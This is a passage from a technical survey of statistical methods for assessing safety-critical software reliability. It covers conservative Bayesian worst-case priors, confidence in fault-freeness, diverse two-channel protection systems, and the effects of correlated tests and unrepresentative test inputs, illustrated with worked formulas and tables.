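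If b = 10⁻³ and ε = b/10 = 10⁻⁴, this gives 2.398 / 0.0009, or about 2,660 demands (the exact formula gives 2,663). Without the prior belief the assessor would need 4,602, so the belief reduces the required testing by about 42%.

For a failure rate, e^(−λt) replaces (1 − p)ⁿ and the arithmetic is otherwise the same. With b = 10⁻⁹ per hour and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the assessor needs 2.398 / (9 × 10⁻¹⁰), or 2.7 billion failure-free hours, instead of 4.6 billion. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take almost 900 years to fly that many hours.

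The next table shows how the requirement depends on θ, with ε = b/10 and 99% confidence throughout.

| Prior confidence θ | Demands for a pfd of 10⁻³ | Hours for 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,543 | 7.5 billion |
| 50% | 5,103 | 5.1 billion |
| 90% | 2,663 | 2.7 billion |
| 95% | 1,834 | 1.8 billion |
| 98% | 782 | 0.8 billion |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

An assessor whose prior confidence is below about 61% needs more testing than the classical method requires. The flat prior spreads probability over all the values above the bound, most of which a test quickly rules out. The worst-case prior instead puts that probability just above the bound, where a test is least able to detect that the bound is exceeded.

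The exact value of the engineering goal, ε, matters less as long as it is well below the bound. With θ = 0.9 and a bound of 10⁻³, changing ε from a tenth of the bound to a hundredth reduces the number of demands required only from 2,663 to 2,421. If ε is half the bound, the number rises to 4,793, more than the classical test needs. If the bound is below ε, the worst-case confidence is zero however long the test, because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out a pfd exactly at ε.

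For the one-in-a-billion target, feasible testing makes almost no difference. A million failure-free hours multiply the odds that the target is met by e^(0.0009), or 1.0009, so an assessor must start at 98.999% confidence to end at 99%. CBI has the same limitation as Littlewood and Strigini's gamma priors, because the assessor must be almost as confident before testing as the claim requires afterwards.

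### Any set of stated beliefs

The 2011 and 2020 results each cover a single stated belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general problem, in which the assessor divides the pfd's range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. For example, the assessor might give 60% to a pfd below 10⁻⁵, 35% to one between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and 5% to one above 10⁻³. The claim being assessed is that the system will handle the next m demands without failing.

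The solution begins by reducing an infinite set of priors to a manageable one. For any prior that fits the stated beliefs, there is another with a single point in each interval that gives the same answer. If pᵢ is the probability of interval i and xᵢ is the point in it, the assessor needs the smallest possible value of

φ = Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ᵐ⁺ⁿ / Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ

after n failure-free demands. It remains to choose one number per interval. Salako and Muhammad proved that a single value y* determines all of them, and that it satisfies

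φ = (1 − y*)ᵐ × (m + n) / n

The worst-case prior puts the probability in each interval as close to y* as possible, which means at the upper end of intervals below y*, at the lower end of intervals above it, and at y* itself in the interval that contains it. Salako and Muhammad describe y* as an attractor. A system with a pfd near y* weakens the claim most, because it is good enough to have probably passed the test but bad enough to have a fair chance of failing later.

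For the assessor who is 99% sure of 10⁻⁵ and has seen 4,602 failure-free demands, y* for the next 1,000 demands is 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, and the formula gives 0.8127 × 5,602 / 4,602 = 0.989. The chance that all 1,000 succeed is therefore at least 98.9%, whatever else the assessor believes.

Worst-case priors of this kind are discrete, with all their probability on a few separate values and none in between. As the assessor states beliefs about more and narrower intervals, these values get closer together and the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian updating with a complete prior.

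To measure how much the shape of a complete prior contributes, Salako and Muhammad started from a flat prior and kept only the probabilities it gives to three intervals of the failure probability, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. A 99% chance that the next 46 demands succeed requires 4,602 failure-free demands with the complete flat prior and 46,861 with only the three interval probabilities. Most of the assessor's belief is in the top interval, from 10⁻⁴ to 1. The flat prior spreads this belief evenly, so the test rules out nearly all of it, but the worst-case prior concentrates it near 2 × 10⁻⁴, where a system could easily pass thousands of demands.

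### When the record includes a failure

Even one failure complicates CBI considerably. If the assessor's lowest interval starts at zero, the worst-case prior puts all of that interval's probability at a pfd of exactly zero. A system with that pfd cannot fail, so observing a failure rules out that value. If there are only two intervals, the remaining probability can then lie arbitrarily close to a pfd of 1, and the worst-case probability of future success is zero however many successes are observed.

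Salako and Muhammad expected readers to find this too conservative, and called the reaction misguided. In their view, the result correctly shows that the stated beliefs are too weak to exclude a terrible system. To get a useful answer after a failure, an assessor needs at least three intervals, with strong evidence that the pfd is very low but not zero. The middle boundary must also be low enough. For the claim about 46 demands, if that boundary is above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, no amount of further testing can support the claim after one failure.

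Zhao and colleagues deal with failures by adding a floor, the lowest pfd that a system of this type could have. Suppose an assessor with θ = 0.9 and ε = 10⁻⁴ wants 99% confidence in 10⁻³. Without failures, this takes 2,663 demands. If one demand fails, the total rises to about 9,300 with a floor of 10⁻⁶ and about 13,900 with a floor of 10⁻⁸. Lowering the floor makes the claim harder to support because a system with a pfd that low would hardly ever fail, so a failure is stronger evidence that the pfd is above ε. An assessor who expects any failures should therefore choose the floor as carefully as θ.

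### Each claim has its own worst case

No single prior is worst for every purpose. The next table varies only the claim. The assessor's belief (99% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵) and the evidence (4,602 failure-free demands) stay the same.

| Claim | Worst place for the 1% doubt | Worst-case result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next demand fails | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Probability that the next 1,000 all succeed | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 98.9% |
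| Probability that the next 100,000 all succeed | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 36.5% |
| Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ | just above 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ | just above 10⁻³ | 99.99% |

The doubt moves from row to row because a different kind of bad system weakens the claim most in each. Even a system with a pfd of 4 × 10⁻⁵ is very likely to fail within 100,000 demands, and it would have passed the test 83% of the time.

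Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing one claim's worst-case prior for another, which they think is an easy mistake to make. If the assessor in the table reused the first row's prior for the last row, they would report 100% confidence instead of 99.99%, because both points of that prior are below 10⁻³. Reusing the last row's prior for the first row would put the expected pfd at 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵, understating the excess over 10⁻⁵ by a factor of about eight. Such errors always favour the system, because the correct prior is by definition at least as unfavourable as any other.

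Bishop and colleagues also warned that it is incorrect to use (1 − w)ᵐ, where w is the worst-case expected pfd, as the chance of surviving m demands. They said an assessor should instead find the prior that gives the lowest chance of survival. The shortcut never overestimates the chance of survival, because the average of (1 − P)ᵐ over any distribution of the pfd P is at least as large as its value at the average pfd. For 100,000 demands, the shortcut gives 33.9%, while the true worst case is 36.5%.

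Conservatism also depends on the model of testing. All of these results assume independent demands with a constant pfd. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the worst-case priors to two dimensions so that one test result can affect the next. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

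Statisticians had studied sets of priors for decades before reliability engineers used them. Robust Bayesian analysis measures how much a conclusion depends on the choice of prior by calculating the highest and lowest answers that a set of priors gives. If the two are close, the exact prior matters little. For the assessor who is 99% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and has seen 4,602 failure-free demands, the expected pfd could be anywhere from zero to 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. A robust analysis would report that whole range, whereas a CBI assessor checks only whether the upper end is acceptable.

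The set of priors considered can also differ. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) starts with one complete prior, supposes that a small fraction of it might be wrong, and calculates the range of posterior results when that fraction can take the form of any single-peaked distribution. This method suits an expert who mostly trusts a particular prior distribution. Most safety assessors seem closer to the position CBI assumes, in which the expert trusts only a few points on the distribution.

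Imprecise probability also allows stated beliefs to be ranges, such as an expert's belief that θ is between 85% and 95%. Salako and Muhammad suggest adding such ranges to CBI. This is simple for a confidence bound, because the lowest θ in the range is always the worst case. With θ at 85%, the requirement for a pfd of 10⁻³ rises from 2,663 demands to 3,177.

Salako and Muhammad also describe CBI as a special case of Γ-maximin, a rule for choosing the action with the best worst-case expected result. Here the assessor can accept or reject the system, and accepts it only if the worst-case probability of success is above an agreed minimum.

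*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) proves that Bayesian conclusions can be robust when the priors come from a family with a few adjustable numbers, but brittle when the priors can take any form that satisfies a few constraints. CBI uses sets of the second kind. It still gives useful bounds for failure-free evidence about a single pfd, but the result of zero after one failure looks very much like brittleness.

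### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Nobody believes in a worst-case prior, since no engineer thinks that a pfd must be either exactly 10⁻⁴ or just above 10⁻³. Bishop and colleagues raised this objection to their own result. They expected that an expert, if asked, would usually add that every value below y is possible, in which case placing all the favourable belief at y misrepresents the expert's view.

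Adding that statement alone would not help for any given test, since the belief below y could be spread as thinly as one likes and the worst case would barely change. The expert has to supply a number. Suppose the expert with 90% confidence in 10⁻⁴ can also defend 95% confidence in 10⁻³. Then 5% of the belief is between the two, and the worst-case prior has it at 10⁻³, where it counts towards the claim. The odds now need to satisfy

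(0.9 × R + 0.05) / 0.05 = 99

where R is how many times more likely a system at 10⁻⁴ is to pass the test than one at 10⁻³. This gives R = 5.44 and n = 1,882, compared with 2,663 without the second statement.

Salako and Muhammad reply that the stated probabilities represent the assessor's beliefs, and the spikes are only a cautious reading of those probabilities. If the result seems too pessimistic, the assessor knows something they have not yet stated, which they can then state and defend. Zhao and colleagues add that a disappointing result is still useful because it identifies which evidence is missing. They also point out that CBI is not always more demanding than other methods, as the 90% row of the earlier table shows.

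This seems a good answer to the complaint about spikes, but CBI is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated. It uses the stated beliefs as given. Suppose an assessor claims 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻⁴, when the evidence justifies only 50%. After 2,663 failure-free demands, they will report 99% confidence that it is at most 10⁻³. The justified prior would give only 91.7%, so the chance that the system misses its target is about eight times what they report.

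The 90% therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems verified in a similar way, and reducing the figure to allow for doubts about the data. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a development method, eight earlier systems that all met the goal would justify 9/10. But to show with 95% confidence that they met it, each of the eight would need about 30,000 failure-free demands for a goal of 10⁻⁴ per demand, or 30 billion failure-free hours for a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

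## Confidence that a system has no faults at all

The assessors in the last section believed that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) was low, for example at most 10⁻⁵. Some assessors can instead defend the belief that the system is fault-free, meaning that it has no design fault that could cause the failure in question, so its pfd is exactly zero. Developers aim for this when they inspect a program or prove it correct, and with simple programs they sometimes succeed. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, made an early case for giving this possibility a probability and using it in reliability claims.

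### How zero differs from nearly zero

A system with pfd p survives m independent demands with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. As m grows, this probability falls towards zero if p is above zero, however small, but stays at 1 if p is zero.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. With a pfd of 10⁻⁵, it has a 90% chance of surviving them all. An assessor who is 90% sure that the system is fault-free can claim at least the same chance, because a fault-free system always survives and a faulty one might. Over longer lifetimes the two beliefs give very different answers:

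| Demands in a lifetime | Survival with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ | Survival with 90% confidence in no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.5% | at least 90% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | at least 90% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | at least 90% |

Let θ now be the assessor's confidence that the system is fault-free. The probability that it will operate without failure for any given period, however long, is at least θ.

Confidence that a program has no faults also carries over from one use to another. A pfd changes with the operational profile, but a fault-free program stays fault-free in any use that has the same range of demands and needs the same responses. A supplier could therefore make one claim about a component that it sells for several models of car.

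A high θ is not enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who is 90% sure that avionics software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. This arguably satisfies the FAA's wording, under which nobody should expect such a failure during the whole life of an aircraft type. But if the software has a fault, it might fail on 1% of flights, which would make the risk on the first flight 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. The assessor also needs evidence that the software would rarely fail even if faulty, which a fairly short failure-free test can provide.

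### The worst case after a failure-free test

Suppose the system has handled n demands without failing, and the assessor wants the chance that it will handle m more. The assessor's belief is θ at a pfd of zero and 1 − θ somewhere above zero. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that, as with other worst-case priors, the least favourable arrangement puts all of the doubt at a single value q. The chance of surviving is then

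R = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

As before, the worst q is an intermediate value.

When m = n, the minimum has a simple formula:

1. Let s = (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system passes the test. Then R = [θ + (1 − θ)s²] / [θ + (1 − θ)s].
2. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − θ)s² + 2θs − θ = 0, and the positive solution is s = √θ / (1 + √θ).
3. At that point R = 2s, so the worst case is R = 2√θ / (1 + √θ).

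If an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no faults (θ = 0.9), the worst-case probability R that it will survive as many future demands as it has already passed is 1.897 / 1.949, or 97.4%. An assessor with no prior knowledge, represented by a flat prior, would get about 50%. The number of demands cancels out, so R is the same for 100 past and 100 future demands as for a million of each. With 1,000 of each, the faulty system that lowers R most fails about once in 1,400 demands and has a 49% chance of passing the test.

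For other values of m, the minimum has to be found numerically:

| Future demands, relative to past ones | No prior knowledge | θ = 50% | θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| As many | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 times as many | 9.1% | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 times as many | 1.0% | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 times as many | 0.1% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Failure-free operation is most useful as evidence when the period being predicted is no longer than the period already observed. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a car fleet in which some system has run for a year without a safety failure. Even if the assessor was only 50% sure beforehand that the system was fault-free, the probability of another failure-free year is above 80%. Over much longer periods, this probability falls back towards θ, which is 50% here.

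They also warn against replacing the worst case with a flat prior over the non-zero failure probabilities. The flat prior looks pessimistic, but a short failure-free test makes most of those probabilities very unlikely. With θ = 50% and 1,000 failure-free demands, the flat prior gives a 99.95% chance of surviving the next 1,000, compared with 82.8% in the worst case.

### A fleet's lifetime

Littlewood and Strigini's example fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in its lifetime. Suppose one of its systems has run for a million hours without failing, and an assessor was 90% sure beforehand that it was fault-free. The chance that the system never fails in the fleet's lifetime, which is 100 times as long as the failure-free run, is then at least 90.5%. With no prior knowledge, the chance would be 1%.

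Almost all of this 90.5% comes from θ. The most damaging faulty system has a failure rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. It would pass the million-hour test 95% of the time, then fail at least once in the fleet's lifetime with 99% probability. To raise the claim from 90.5% to 95%, the assessor would need 32 million failure-free hours, and for 99% they would need 340 million, more than three fleet lifetimes. (With a flat prior these figures would be 1.9 billion and 9.9 billion.)

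Confidence that a system will survive the fleet's lifetime also does not establish that it meets aviation's hourly limit. With θ = 90%, the worst-case expected failure rate after t failure-free hours is 0.039 / t. After a million hours this is 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 39 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition. Reaching that limit takes 39 million failure-free hours, which is far fewer than the three billion needed for a classical 95% bound but still too many to fly before certification.

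*Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) examines whether a long failure-free record raises θ, using "perfection" to mean fault-freeness. According to a later paper by the same group, it found that in the worst case θ does not grow even after infinitely many successful tests. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could all be on a pfd so close to zero that the tests would never reveal it.

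The assessor can avoid this only by stating more of their prior beliefs. Suppose they assign 90% probability to a pfd of zero, 7% to one between zero and 10⁻⁴, and 3% to one above 10⁻⁴. According to a formula from Salako and Muhammad, a long enough failure-free record removes the 3% and raises the worst-case θ to 0.9 / 0.97, or 92.8%, but the 7% remains however long the test lasts.

### A complex channel with a simple backup

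Confidence in fault-freeness is most useful when a system has two channels and either one can make it safe. At Sizewell B, nobody could plausibly claim that the software-based protection system was free of design faults, but someone might have claimed it for the simple hard-wired backup. Littlewood's work on the Sizewell B assessment led to *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012).

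Let pA be the complex channel's pfd and pB the probability that the simple channel has any fault that matters. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. If the simple channel is fault-free, it never fails, so the system never fails.
3. If the simple channel has a fault, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does.
4. The system's pfd is therefore at most the probability that the complex channel fails on this demand and the simple channel has a fault.

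Whether the simple channel has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. For someone who already knows pA and pB, learning that it has one gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail this time. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

system pfd ≤ pA × pB

With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. Testers could support the value of pA with about 4,600 failure-free demands, but they would need about 460,000 to support 10⁻⁵ by testing the whole system. Multiplying the pfds of two channels would not be valid, because a demand that is hard for one program is often hard for another.

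The second channel has a drawback, because either channel can also shut the reactor down when there is no emergency. Littlewood and Rushby include these unnecessary shutdowns when they calculate the total risk.

### When the multiplication fails

The bound assumes that the assessor knows pA and pB. In practice they are uncertain about both, and the two uncertainties may be connected.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers of both channels understood the requirements. If they did, pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. If they did not, pA is 10⁻² and pB is 10⁻¹. The averages are 1.09 × 10⁻³ for pA and 1.09 × 10⁻² for pB, and their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the correct average of the product is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is about eight times as high because nearly all of the risk comes from the case where the developers misunderstood the requirements.

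*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* answers "likely no" to the question of whether an assessor can reasonably treat the two beliefs as independent. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for a connection is a cause that affects both channels, such as a misread requirement or a shared sensor. They give this a probability C and assume that the system then always fails, so that

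system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values when there is no such cause. For C they suggest 10⁻⁵, the lowest value that British nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause faults. With PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both were 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels soon stops helping, because C sets a floor.

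In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had selected the "healthiest" of the two computers that controlled the fuel pumps, but a fault stopped that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby regard this as essentially a common-cause failure, because a mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy disabled both the pumps and the warning.

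For some kinds of failure, independence may be easier to defend. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the argument to calculations that finish too late. Engineers measure how long the complex channel takes to run, and analyse the simple channel mathematically to show that it can never miss a deadline. Burns and Littlewood argue that beliefs based on such different methods can be independent, but they assume that the deadlines are correct.

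*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that separate beliefs about each channel are enough, with no assumption about how those beliefs are connected. Littlewood and Rushby summarize the result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

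Nothing limits the pfd in the remaining 15%, and this greatly affects the expected pfd. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) considers an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that the second channel's probability, pB, is below 10⁻². The worst-case expected pfd is about 0.05, because the two 5% doubts might coincide and both channels might then be useless. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no worse than 10⁻³ and pB no worse than 10⁻¹, this figure drops to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. Certainty about a modest bound therefore lowers the expected pfd much more than 95% confidence in a strong one.

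### Nearly fault-free channels

The same 2017 paper replaces "fault-free" with "quasi-perfect", meaning that the channel's pfd is at most some very small number ε. ε should be small enough that the system would probably never fail in its lifetime. For example, a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands without failure if its pfd is 10⁻⁴.

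With pB now the probability that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

system pfd ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term covers a quasi-perfect channel, which fails with probability at most ε. The second term is unchanged, and setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

For pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², an ε of 10⁻⁷ raises the bound only from 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. The reactor's ε of 10⁻⁴ would raise it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. An assessor who needs a low system pfd therefore needs an ε well below that pfd, even if a larger ε would be good enough for one channel's lifetime.

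In return, failure-free tests can raise confidence, since a channel whose probability of failure per demand is just above ε will eventually fail. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with ε = 10⁻⁶ and a prior probability of at least 90% that the channel has no faults. Their upper bound on the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect is about 10% after one demand, 4.7% after 1,000, 2.5% after 100,000 and one in a million after 10 million. The large drop comes only when the number of demands is several times 1/ε, so the test is still long.

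### What could justify θ

A formal proof is the most direct evidence that a system has no faults, but the specification may be wrong, so the probability that the proof is valid is not θ. Littlewood and Rushby reduce the difference by counting only violations of the critical safety properties as failures, instead of every departure from detailed requirements. They cite a suggestion that assessors could credibly put the probability of a fault between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, depending on how much the analysis covered and how much they trust the tools.

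Proof and inspection are both more convincing for a simple system. A protection channel that compares a few sensor readings with fixed limits has few places where a fault could be, and engineers may be able to examine all of them. This is why the simple channel in the two-channel argument does as little as possible.

An assessor can also use data on verification to estimate the probability that a system has no faults. Suppose that programs of a certain kind typically have two faults before verification, and that verification catches each one with probability 95%. If it catches them independently, it removes both with probability 0.95², or about 90%. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that the 95% has to come from projects where the number of faults was known, which nobody can be sure of. Subtle faults are also likely to escape together, contrary to the independence assumption.

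Testing can help if the assessor knows something about how faults behave. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, use testability, roughly the probability that a program with at least one fault will fail a test. If any fault would cause failure in at least one test in 1,000 on average, then 4,602 failure-free tests raise θ from 50% to 99%. But the assessor would have to show that faults causing less frequent failures are impossible, which is about as hard as showing that there are no faults.

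The remaining source is the record of earlier products from the same organization. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a development method turns that record into a value of θ, if the projects are similar enough. Nobody can know that the predecessors were fault-free, only that they ran for a long time without failing, so Strigini and Povyakalo propose treating each one as having a pfd close to zero instead. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) develops a conservative Bayesian treatment of such records that needs very little prior information from the assessor.

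This helps more when the lifetime is short. For the reactor, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ is close enough to zero because it gives a 99% chance of surviving all 100 lifetime demands, and simulated demands could support that pfd for each predecessor. For the same chance of surviving the fleet's 100 million hours, each predecessor would need a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which no feasible record could support. The method is therefore promising for protection systems but almost useless for flight control.

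### Doubts about assessing θ

Littlewood and Rushby interpret θ, the probability that a program is fault-free, as the share of fault-free programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same task using the same methods. This answers the objection that such a probability seems meaningless because a program either has faults or does not. It does not provide a way to measure θ, since most critical programs are written only once.

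A more serious objection is that people may be bad at estimating θ. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts judge probabilities well only when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true pfd. Strigini and Povyakalo use this to argue against asking for a complete prior, but it applies to θ too. Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience of assessing the probability of a fault in this way and that "we really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice".

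They reply that certification already depends on such judgements. They argue that the work DO-178B requires is best understood as gathering evidence that software may be fault-free, and that the service record of software developed to its strictest levels supports this. They also expect a long failure-free record to persuade people that a program has no faults, rather than that it has a tiny pfd. The 2015 result weakens this second argument, because the argument holds only for assessors who can rule out very small pfds in advance.

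In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed testing the theory by experiment. They observed that good safety-critical software should show no faults after development and no failures in service, which leaves little to measure. Strigini and Povyakalo think that, until someone produces data to test the theory, the method is most useful to organizations with good internal records and to regulators who want to check how much of a claim depends on an optimistic prior.

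A single failure reduces both θ and the worst-case chance of future success to zero. Critics could also call the approach fragile for this reason, but Strigini and Povyakalo consider it an advantage. When a product thought to be free of design faults has a failure that might come from one, its operators normally withdraw it until the fault is fixed or shown to matter only rarely. The fixed version is a new product and needs a new θ.

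An overestimate of θ is more harmful because a failure-free record cannot reveal it. If the evidence justified a θ of only 50% for the fleet's system instead of 90%, the worst-case chance of a failure-free lifetime would be 51.6% instead of 90.5%.

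## Correlated tests, unrepresentative inputs and missed failures

A failure-free record cannot correct an overconfident prior, and it can mislead even an assessor with a sound prior if the test did not work as they assumed. The calculations so far assume that test outcomes are independent, that inputs follow the operational profile, that the oracle detects every failure and that nobody changes the system. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true failure rate can be far above the calculated bound even when the record contains no failures.

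### Outcomes that depend on each other

Failures often cluster. An aircraft in turbulence may meet a run of difficult inputs, and a program that corrupts its own memory may keep failing until someone restarts it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with two numbers. One is the pfd, x. The other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. For x to stay the same on every demand, the probability that a failure follows a success must be (1 − λ)x / (1 − x), so

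P(n successes in a row) = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the outcomes are independent and the probability of n failure-free tests is the usual (1 − x)ⁿ. Failures cluster if λ is larger than x (positive correlation) and tend to be isolated if it is smaller (negative correlation).

A known, moderate correlation multiplies the required length of a test by a fixed factor. Failures arrive in runs that average 1 / (1 − λ) demands, so a test has fewer separate chances to detect one. With λ = 0.9, a classical test needs about 46,000 failure-free demands for 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, compared with 4,603 for independent demands. With λ = 1, the first outcome decides all the others, so further testing adds no evidence. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would then pass a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

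Assessors rarely know λ, but they can say how likely they think positive correlation is. Call this φ. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds the worst-case prior, which puts all of φ on a system just above the bound b with λ = 1. For an assessor with prior confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, the confidence in b after n failure-free demands is then, almost exactly,

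θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

The last term in the denominator does not shrink as n grows. The table adds a 1% doubt about independence (φ = 0.01) to the earlier example, in which an assessor who was 90% sure that the probability of failure per demand was at most 10⁻⁴ needed 2,663 failure-free demands to be 99% confident that it was at most 10⁻³. In the last column, the 90% is instead confidence that the system is fault-free.

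| Failure-free demands | No doubt | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| 2,663 | 99.0% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% | 98.9% |

With a 1% doubt about whether the tests are independent, confidence peaks at 98.1% and then falls as failure-free testing continues, so it never reaches 99%. After 50,000 demands, a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ should have failed about five times, so perfect correlation becomes the likelier explanation for the absence of failures. A doubt of 0.3% raises the number of demands needed for 99% confidence from 2,663 to about 3,310, and a doubt of 0.4% raises it to about 3,750. At 0.5%, no amount of failure-free testing is enough.

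Salako and Zhao also tried three complete priors, which gave between 60% and 83% initial confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴. With a 5% belief in positive correlation, confidence rose, peaked and then declined towards zero under all three, so the fall is not just a result of concentrating the prior on a few points.

The effect on a bound can be enormous. For 100,000 failure-free tests and ε = 10⁻⁵, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives a 99% bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ under independence and 0.1 with φ = 0.35%, which is about 2,100 times worse. (The formula above, with the θ of 70% that reproduces the first figure, gives 0.26 for the second.)

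Correlation does little harm in several cases:

- Belief in negative correlation barely changes the result, because failures that rarely cluster are hard to miss in a long test.
- If the system may be fault-free, confidence never falls. It rises towards θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ), which is 98.9% in the table.
- Early in a test, the results with and without the doubt are close, and they stay close for longer if the prior confidence is high.
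- A few failures in a long record can help, since perfectly correlated outcomes would be all successes or all failures. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after a great deal more testing.

If the perfect correlation assumed in the worst case continued into service, a system that had passed its first demand would never fail, whatever its pfd. The worst case is dangerous only if the correlation came from the test itself, for example because all the inputs were easy. Salako and Zhao suggest checking whether predictions of future failure-free operation are more robust than bounds on the pfd to doubt about whether the tests are independent.

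Engineers can best justify treating tests as independent when the system returns to the same starting state before each demand, as many reactor protection systems do. Restarting a system does not always restore that state. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers, so each run starts with some data left over from the last.

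### Inputs that differ from real use

Suppose a reactor protection system passes 4,603 simulated demands, which gives 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³. Large pipe breaks were 1% of the simulated demands but will be 5% of the real ones. If the system fails only on large breaks, it could fail on up to 10% of them without exceeding the bound under the simulated mix, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. At that rate, its pfd in real use would be 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, five times the bound.

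If real use reaches the faulty inputs f times as often as the test did, the assessor has to multiply the bound by f. Nobody knows where the fault is, so a careful assessor uses the largest f for any type of demand. For a type that the test left out, f is infinite and the test gives no bound.

In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a 2013 mailing-list thread, Bishop warned that a profile radically different from the tested one can increase the failure rate massively. He added that tests with deliberately "fair" coverage make the estimate fairly insensitive to the profile. For example, if testers split their tests equally among three types of demand, no type can be more than three times as common in use as in the tests, so f is at most 3, provided the demands within each type are realistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, from Britain's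 Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, suggested testing under several plausible profiles, which takes more tests but not an impractical number.

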